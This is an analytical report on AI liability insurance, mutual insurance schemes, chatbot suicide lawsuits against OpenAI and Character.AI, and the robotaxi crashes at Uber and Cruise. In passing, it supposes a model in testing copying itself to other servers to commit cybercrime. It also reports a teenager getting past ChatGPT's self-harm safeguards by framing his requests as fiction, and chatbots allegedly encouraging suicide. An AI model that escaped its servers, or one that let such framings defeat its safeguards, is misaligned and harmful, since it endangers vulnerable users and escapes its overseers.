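| $131 billion | The money Anthropic has on hand |

A developer without insurance pays any damages out of its own money, so it has more reason to be careful than it would with insurance that didn't take its precautions into account. But it has no insurer to check its systems and charge it for their risks before anyone is hurt. A large enough disaster would also cost more than it could pay. Insurers that specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest companies at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

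Insurance could also affect executives personally, because companies buy directors' and officers' insurance to protect them if they are sued over their decisions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, suggested that this insurance could strengthen the voluntary White House accord. If a company reported a safety problem internally, as the accord expects, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny its directors cover. That would put the directors' own money at risk and give them a strong reason to fix the problem. But it could also make them prefer that nobody write the problem down, much as lawyers kept evidence of security failings out of sight in cyber insurance.

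### Testing a system before insuring it

Before selling a policy, insurers that specialise in AI often test the system in simulations to see how likely it is to make mistakes. One of these insurers, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has backing from Lloyd's, and its co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Even a small policy shows customers and investors that an outsider has examined the system and is willing to risk money on it.

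A 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, led by AIUC, sets out how such testing should work. The insurer asks about the system's safeguards and how well the company's staff understand AI. It checks whether an auditor has tested the system against a recognised standard. It then measures the system's performance, has experts try to make it misbehave and, where it makes sense, creates faults around it to see how it responds. Testing continues after the insurer sells the policy, because the system and its uses change.

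An insurer can use test results in place of a claims history when it sets a price. Suppose a customer service agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of 10,000 simulated conversations, a rate of 0.2%. Over a million real conversations a year, the insurer can expect 2,000 serious mistakes. If one in 100 leads to a claim of $5,000, the expected cost is $100,000 a year. Halving the rate of mistakes saves the insurer $50,000 a year, some of which it can pass on as a discount.

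Testing a system in simulation works for common mistakes but is much less useful for disasters. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, by a standard statistical rule. But the tests would almost certainly miss a fault that causes a catastrophe once in a million uses. The estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way with real customers as it does in the simulation.

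Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores to set prices, but their recommendation doesn't show that safer developers already pay less. Badly rated nuclear plants do pay insurance surcharges, and the study of monitored drivers suggests that the prospect of a discount can change how people drive. But an AI developer might gain far more from cutting back on safety than a driver gains from speeding. Several of the people who wrote the report also have a financial interest in AI insurance. Four work for AIUC, and others work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic or OpenAI.

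### Where insurers add most

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurance reduces harm in some industries and not in others. He works for AIUC, which would benefit if AI insurance grows, but he says the company did not fund the research.

He first asks what would make a company careless even without insurance. It might be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause, expect a government rescue, or underestimate the danger. Insurance adds moral hazard, and insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, prices and research more than offset it. If the company was already taking about the right amount of care, insurers have little to improve and can easily make things worse.

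Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and how bad the harm is. The table gives his examples for AI.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | Someone follows a chatbot's faulty advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted text |
| **Rare, costing more than $100 million** | A coding agent puts a bug into a client's core systems and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

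Insurers are least useful when the harm falls on a developer's own customers. Developers lose business when their chatbots make things up, and one that solves the problem gains an advantage over its rivals, so they would work on it even if nobody could sue. Insurers can still help business customers judge a complex system, but they are already starting to sell this service, so Trout sees little reason for the government to intervene.

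Insurers could add most to developers' incentives for safety when a rare catastrophe would harm third parties. These victims aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and a developer that prevents a disaster gets little credit from its customers. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. One company's disaster could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, so each developer bears only part of the damage its carelessness causes.

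Developers may also misjudge the danger. If several companies disagree about how risky a system is, the one that most underestimates the risk is likely to build it fastest. Trout thinks established insurers are better at avoiding this mistake, because they have insured against other disasters and lose money when they are too optimistic. But a founder who is too optimistic will also see little need for insurance, which is one reason Trout wants to make it compulsory.

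Trout was surprised to find that the usual argument for compulsory insurance, that companies can't pay for the harm they cause, is not the strongest one for large AI developers. In mid-2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid a $20 billion bill, though it might have bankrupted the start-ups. Anthropic could now pay that bill more than six times over. Trout argues that other pressures matter more. He doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

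### The race for market share

Trout considers competition the more important pressure. In 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its revenue for the previous year, which makes sense only if they expected an enormous market. Several industry leaders also say that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the future of humanity. A company that believes this will put its money into whatever research helps it win.

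As evidence that developers neglect the worst risks, he cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence fits his account, but it doesn't prove that competition was the cause.

In a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017), the fear of going out of business can make a company more or less careful, depending on the main threat to its survival. If that threat is a large damages award, the company may take more care than society needs. If it is low profits, the company may take even less care than one that simply can't pay for the harm it causes. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth.

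That description fits Anthropic less well now, since it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But according to thezvi's commentary, the company still expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI that can improve itself.

Trout does not think premiums alone would slow the race. If a premium reflects the damages a developer would otherwise expect to pay, the developer faces the same choice between safety and speed as before. Insurers can change the outcome by setting conditions and doing safety research themselves. An insurer that covers several rivals does not care which of them wins, so it has no reason to give up safety for speed. Trout expects this to raise the minimum level of safety, but not to bring every developer up to the best level for society.

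### A compulsory mutual for catastrophes

Trout compares two laws that would require developers to buy insurance. The one he considers worse would apply to many developers and businesses that use AI, and would cover mostly small accidents. Policies might pay up to about $100 million and could contain many exclusions. Several insurers would compete, and some would probably underprice their policies to win customers and collect data. The catastrophes that worry him most would remain uninsured.

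A better law would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they owned together. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could use one to meet the requirement without any outsider judging its safety.

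A single insurer would keep more of the benefit from its own safety research, because no competitor could take its customers once they became safer. Mutuals also have a good record of preventing losses, and even critics of regulation by insurance agree that specialised insurers can do well. The mutual would carry out safety research and inspections for its members, much as the nuclear industry's mutual relies on shared inspections. Trout thinks government approval could protect developers from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety practices.

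He also argues that a mutual could prevent mistakes by a single developer. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If each decides alone, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will release it. If at least three must judge it safe before any can release it, the chance of a mistaken release falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume the developers' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for companies that use similar methods and tests.

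A single insurer's incentive to improve safety also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does, so the insurer could limit its payouts by discouraging any developer from raising the standard. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for harm even when everyone followed normal practice, so it would have more reason to improve that practice.

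### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when accidents are independent, so that many premiums pay for a few claims. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of the AI systems in use depend on three model providers. A defect in one model could therefore produce claims from thousands of businesses at once.

Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 300 businesses that use the same model, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $30 million a year and will almost never face more than ten claims. If they all come from one shared defect, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1% chance of owing $3 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to stay solvent. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures by model providers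 for now, which would leave that risk with the developers.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have too few members to spread the risk. If five developers each bought $20 billion of cover and paid 10% of that amount a year, the mutual would collect $10 billion annually. One full claim would use up two years of premiums. If all five had made the same mistake, the claims could reach $100 billion, or ten years of premiums, while the disaster was hurting the members' own businesses.

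Some industry officials have called for the government to cover losses that insurers can't. If this cover were free, developers would have less reason to be careful, because taxpayers would pay for the worst outcomes. In earlier work, Trout proposed that the government charge developers for it according to their risk, but governments have often struggled to set charges that way. America's federal terrorism insurance programme charges roughly flat rates, and there is evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

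### Pricing without past losses

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so insurers can't use past cases to estimate how often one will. Figures on small accidents also go out of date quickly as AI systems improve. Trout argues that insurers can price dangers they know about even with few past cases, as they did with nuclear accidents. They do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as, before 2001, a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September. AI could pose both kinds of danger, so the mutual would need people to look for new ways a system could fail.

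According to Trout, insurers without good data would probably charge a yearly premium of more than 10% of a policy's maximum payout, or more than $2 billion for $20 billion of cover. A $2 billion premium would equal the expected yearly loss if each developer caused a $20 billion disaster once every ten years. If the true rate were once every 100 years, the expected yearly loss would be $200 million, and the rest of the premium would mostly reflect uncertainty. Halving that risk would justify a discount of about $100 million.

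### Is the premium large enough to slow a race?

A $100 million insurance discount would hardly influence a company the size of Anthropic. According to thezvi, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed about $800 billion to computing power. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites media reports suggesting that investors could value the company at $1.5 trillion or more. Even if cutting safety doubled a $2 billion premium, the extra $2 billion a year would be only 0.13% of that value. A small improvement in Anthropic's position against OpenAI could be worth more than that.

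Gan's model of the race gives a similar result. In it, labs accept a month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least 8.25%. If each lab has $1.5 trillion at stake and pays an accurate premium to cover $20 billion of harm to the public, that threshold falls only to about 8.14%, so the labs slow down very little. Lowering it to 2.75% would require $3 trillion of cover for each lab, but American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion in capital to pay for every kind of loss.

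Refusing cover could have a much larger effect. Under a compulsory scheme, a developer can't operate without insurance, so the insurer's decision works like a licensing decision. In the invented example from the first section, three developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 100, and one can raise its chance by 15 percentage points and save 2 by cutting its testing. If the insurer would refuse cover on discovering the cut, and so keep that developer out of the race, a 36% chance of discovery is enough to make the cut unprofitable, even if the developer never pays damages.

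So the mandate's success depends more on whether the insurer would refuse to cover a leading developer than on how accurately it sets premiums. An outside insurer that refused would lose one of its few customers. In a mutual, the developer's rivals would help decide, and they would gain if the developer had to stop. They might use safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor, or agree on weak standards so that none of them had to slow down. Nuclear operators had less reason to do either, because they were not competing for a prize that only one of them could win.

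## Chatbot lawsuits: what claims of harm to users have changed

Insurers have little risk to charge for unless courts make developers pay for harm. The first substantial test of whether courts will do so is a group of American lawsuits by people who say a chatbot pushed them or a relative towards suicide, delusion or violence. Two of these cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, set the pattern for the rest.

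### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app whose users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports her allegations that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and responded inadequately when her son spoke of harming himself. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. Google has said Character.AI is a separate company whose model it never designed or managed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026).

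The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the suit proceed, including the claims of negligence and strict product liability. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Her decision does not bind other courts, and the case ended before an appeals court could review it.

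In January 2026, all the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the families in four other cases. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes a filing describing "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". The parties did not disclose the terms, so other developers cannot tell from these settlements what a similar claim might cost them.

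### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later talked to it about suicide, and killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

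The family's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's own records. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins that takes the family's side, lists the complaint's figures: OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the conversations continued.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" of the product and pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he turned to had ignored him. According to Orlins, OpenAI added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by saying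 he was inventing a character for a story.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to handle the Raines' lawsuit together with similar suits so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. There were 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), or 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

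No jury appears to have decided any of these lawsuits. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The coordinated cases also have no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT counts as a product or its answers as speech.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

Several suits concern harm to someone other than the chatbot's user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. A second suit over the same deaths is in federal court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that OpenAI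 must defend both suits because a judge found in April 2026 that the claims were not similar enough for the state case to replace the federal one. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

Two groups of suits follow school shootings. After the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, families filed seven suits (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities even after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". The province has also sued, according to the Lithuanian news report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt).

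Families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University also blame ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss their amended suits, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

James Gates's claim that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him may be the weakest of these. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Gates would have to prove in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, both that there was a plot and that ChatGPT contributed to it.

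In the Tumbler Ridge case, as in the Raines', some of the plaintiffs' best evidence comes from OpenAI's own monitoring. Ramakrishnan raised this problem about developers that look for dangers, though a company can protect itself by acting on the warnings it finds.

### Did OpenAI hurry to beat Google?

The claim that matters most for the race is that OpenAI rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, compressing months of planned safety testing into a week. Four families who sued in November 2025 also say that OpenAI shortened its testing to gain an advantage over competitors, according to Particle.news' *Families Sue OpenAI in California, Alleging ChatGPT Role in Four Suicides*. Tech Justice Law, which represents several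 plaintiffs, describes OpenAI's approach as a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens.

Outside reporting gives this some support. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees had felt pressure to finish their tests in time for the launch, and had done so in about a week. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners on safety.

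But those tests were mainly meant to check whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Spending longer on them might not have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a fault that months of testing with short conversations could miss. To prove that the rushed testing caused a death, the families would have to show that a normal schedule would have exposed the fault and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

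Plaintiffs could win without proving that the company rushed its product to market. A claim of strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, however long the company tested it. Evidence of haste is more useful for showing negligence or persuading a jury to award punitive damages.

Google now faces a similar accusation. In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued the company over months of conversations in which its Gemini chatbot allegedly helped her plan a suicide, which she did not attempt. Their lawyers say Google's executives knew the model released in December 2025 was the company's most dangerous yet but rushed it out to gain ground on competitors. Google's reply, in Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, describes the crisis information its products display and does not mention the timing of the release. If both sets of plaintiffs are right,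 the two companies behaved as race models predict.

### Which product changes followed the lawsuits?

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed their products since the first lawsuits. The table lists the main changes alongside the lawsuits and other public pressure.

| Date | Lawsuits and public pressure | Changes to the products |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces new safeguards for minors |
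| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes a list of safeguards it hopes to improve, on the same day |
| September 2025 | Garcia and Adam Raine's father testify to a US Senate subcommittee | OpenAI introduces parental controls and says ChatGPT will not discuss suicide with under-18s |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s. OpenAI announces looser limits on conversations about mental health |
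| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| January and February 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle. The San Francisco court coordinates the ChatGPT cases | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| By May 2026 | | Character.AI adds age verification and more content filters |

The companies have only loosely connected their changes to the lawsuits. Thubron writes that OpenAI made several changes as a result of the Raines' lawsuit. In its own post of 26 August, OpenAI said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had led it to publish its plans earlier than intended, but it did not mention the suit. In explaining its age limit, Character.AI acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use chatbots, according to Duffy. Those questions could have come from regulators or journalists as easily as from a court.

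The order of events doesn't show which of these causes led to the changes. Character.AI limited teenagers' use a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won the right to proceed, but only weeks after the Senate hearing. Meta tightened its chatbots' rules for teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation, though it faced no comparable suit over a death. 404 Media attributes Character.AI's later filters and age checks partly to regulation, and other changes that users disliked to the high cost of running AI apps. OpenAI had commercial reasons to retire GPT-4o because it had newer models to offer.

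The strongest evidence that the lawsuits had some influence is from August 2025, when OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines sued. But OpenAI loosened some of its restrictions within weeks, while the suit was still pending, which suggests that many users disliked them. Most of the changes protect teenagers or people in crisis, and none of those in the table adds testing of new models before release.

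### How copyright gets a firmer safeguard

The Raines complain that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. A later case makes a similar comparison. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned how she could stop taking her medicine. Realtid's Swedish report *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* says her parents object that OpenAI's rules let users talk its models out of their limits on medical advice, but not out of refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

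Copyright owners can already collect large sums, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors showed. A developer that expects to pay them has good reason to adopt a firm rule. If this explains the difference, clearer liability for injuries could produce firmer safeguards against those too. But recognising a passage from a known book is also technically easier than judging whether a conversation is becoming dangerous, so the comparison is only suggestive.

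### What the claims cost a small company and a large one

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month for revenue, before any legal fees or payments to victims. The lawsuits may have hastened the bankruptcy, but they can hardly have been its main cause.

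The sale may leave little money for victims. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company would buy the app for that sum and Disney would pay another $20 million for a licence to the technology. Together, the deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Character.ai has said it wants to use the bankruptcy to settle all the legal claims against it, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. A hearing on whether to approve the sales was due on 7 December.

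Much of the company's value had already gone elsewhere. Weeks before Garcia sued, Google agreed to its $2.7 billion licensing deal and hired the founders and dozens of employees (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Disney later hired 66 of the remaining 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years (Realtid, *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*), four times what the company's assets would sell for.

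A developer can become judgment-proof this way without suffering a catastrophe, if its most valuable assets are people who can leave. Courts can limit the problem by letting victims pursue whoever hires them. Garcia sued Google as well as the start-up, and the bankruptcy judge did not approve the protection from liability that Disney and the former staff had negotiated.

Lawsuits look like a much smaller financial threat to OpenAI than to Character.AI. If 50 claims cost OpenAI $10 million each, roughly the value regulators place on a life, the total would be $500 million. Its rival Anthropic took in that much about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. A single $10 million award would have cost Character.AI nearly two months of revenue at its peak. Many of the claims against OpenAI do not involve a death, but a jury could add punitive damages. Even at $100 million each, the 50 claims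 would cost less than a month of Anthropic's revenue.

A company that expects lawsuits to cost it $500 million can easily justify adding parental controls or responding better to a user in crisis, because these measures cost far less. It could justify postponing a new model only if the delay cost less than it saved in damages. This may be why the suits coincided with changes for teenagers while the companies kept releasing models. The threat does at least extend to rivals, since OpenAI, Google and Character.AI have all faced such suits.

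### Proving that a chatbot caused the harm

Chatbot cases are well suited to liability claims because the plaintiffs can often identify who was harmed and which company's product was involved. The user had an account with the company, which stored the conversations, so there is a written record of what the product did to the victim over several months. Most other accidents leave no such record.

Even this record rarely shows what would have happened without the chatbot. According to Orlins, the Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI dropped self-harm from its list of forbidden subjects in February 2025, and that the share of Adam's chats that were about self-harm then rose tenfold. The rise fits their claim that the change made him worse, but he may also have talked about self-harm more because his condition was deteriorating anyway.

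This objection is weaker in other cases. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Mathias, who died in Lebanon in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness. Their account removes one competing explanation, but it does not show that ChatGPT caused his death.

Bowen Wan's case also has physical evidence. After ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for reducing her dose to zero, the level of the medicine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest effective level. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to patients who take their medicine. The medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not replace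 professional care and that newer models are better at recognising urgent cases.

When a user attacks someone else, the plaintiffs also have to show why the company should be liable for a crime the user chose to commit. They may argue that the chatbot encouraged the attack, or that the company knew enough to prevent it. The families from Tumbler Ridge make the second argument, so their case depends partly on what the police would have done with a warning.

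Harm spread thinly over many people is much harder to prove. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users would have a breakdown each year anyway, and that a careless design raises the number to 1,200. The design causes 200 breakdowns, but the chance that it caused any one victim's breakdown is only 200 in 1,200, or 17%. Civil courts normally require victims to show that the design more likely than not caused their harm. With only these statistics, all 1,200 could lose, and the developer would pay for none of the harm. The design would have to more than double the number of breakdowns before statistics alone could meet that standard. Stored conversations help because they may show which users the design affected.

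After a catastrophe, the harm would be obvious, but it could be difficult to trace to one developer. If terrorists had used an AI system to make a weapon, its developer could blame them for misusing it, as OpenAI blames Adam Raine, and argue that a rival's system would have given the same help. If the system had acted on its own, investigators would need logs of what it did. Those logs might be incomplete or lost in the disaster, and if the system was used only internally, its developer would have decided what to record.

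## Robotaxis: what crashes cost Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Proving that a self-driving car injured someone is usually easier than proving that a chatbot did, because the injury is physical and the car's sensors record the collision. Uber, Cruise (a subsidiary of General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet) raced to carry passengers without a driver. Uber and Cruise each gave up some time after one of its cars hit a pedestrian, though both also had other reasons.

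### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

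Uber's software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because both companies considered the systems incompatible. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

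The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* also attributes poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department. In autumn 2017, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

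Five days before the fatal crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller told executives in an email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also asked them to put a second person back in each car, Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports.

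Uber was far behind Waymo, its main rival. 12News, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Uber's cars were struggling to drive 13 miles in Arizona without a human intervening, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The roads were different and the companies may not have counted interventions in the same way, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Uber staff were under growing pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of the year and to impress top executives, according to Autofile (2018). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the programme, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weak.

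### Why Uber sold its self-driving unit

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days on undisclosed terms, according to *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018). A year later, a prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability (Fortune, 2019).

The interruption to testing was more serious. Uber took its cars off public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. In May, the company closed its Arizona programme and dismissed 300 test drivers (Pullen, 2018, *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*). Uber resumed testing on public roads in December with two operators in each car, a new safety department and software that no longer delayed braking. When the NTSB published its findings in late 2019, Uber was still limiting its tests to a one-mile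 loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Uber and its investors kept funding self-driving technology after the crash. Spending on Uber's research division fell from $129 million in the second quarter of 2018 to $89 million in the fourth, according to Carrier Management (2019). But Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that the company planned to raise its spending on self-driving and other new technology. In 2019, Toyota, SoftBank and another investor put $1 billion into the division at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

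Uber sold its self-driving unit to a start-up called Aurora in December 2020. The deal valued the unit at $4 billion, according to Hu, Bellon and Lee. They report that Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, had refocused the company on rides and food delivery since the pandemic began. He told them that the sale would help Uber become profitable, but that this was not the main reason for it.

Uber's self-driving unit was spending about $500 million a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). The article lists the crash among the unit's troubles, along with a lawsuit from Waymo and the industry's discovery that self-driving cars would take longer and cost more than expected. Because investors valued the unit so highly after the crash, its later fall in value probably had more to do with money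 and slow progress than with the crash. The crash still stopped Uber's road testing for nine months when the company was already behind.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

In February 2022, Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Cruise's staff disagreed about whether the cars were ready. Some former employees said the company had launched too early, while another said it had tested the cars thoroughly, including billions of miles in simulation. In 2023, chief executive Kyle Vogt focused on expansion. One person who worked at Cruise said it was aiming for annual revenue of $150 million and that Vogt made deployment decisions "on the fly at night".

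*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. The comparison covers only about 750,000 miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo, so it is suggestive at best.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a side collision and failed to detect her underneath, so the car pulled over, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

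Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging in meetings with regulators the next day. They relied on a video that showed it, but connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. Company leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the accident, according to the blogger Dan Luu's summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The DMV said the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its whole fleet off the road nationwide, including cars with human drivers.

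Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that Cruise's staff had not meant to mislead regulators (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The firm called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" in its report (quoted in EV inFocus, *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry*). Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety regulator a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

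Cruise lost its permit partly because it didn't tell regulators about the dragging on the first day. If it had, it might have kept operating with the same software. Other companies could therefore conclude that they need to be more open with regulators, but see no need to test for longer before expanding.

### Small fines and a lost permit

The payments that followed the crash were tiny compared with what Cruise was already losing.

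| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8–12 million |
| Fine from the federal road safety regulator | $1.5 million |
| Criminal fine | $500,000 |
| Fine Cruise proposed to California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| Total | about $10–14 million |
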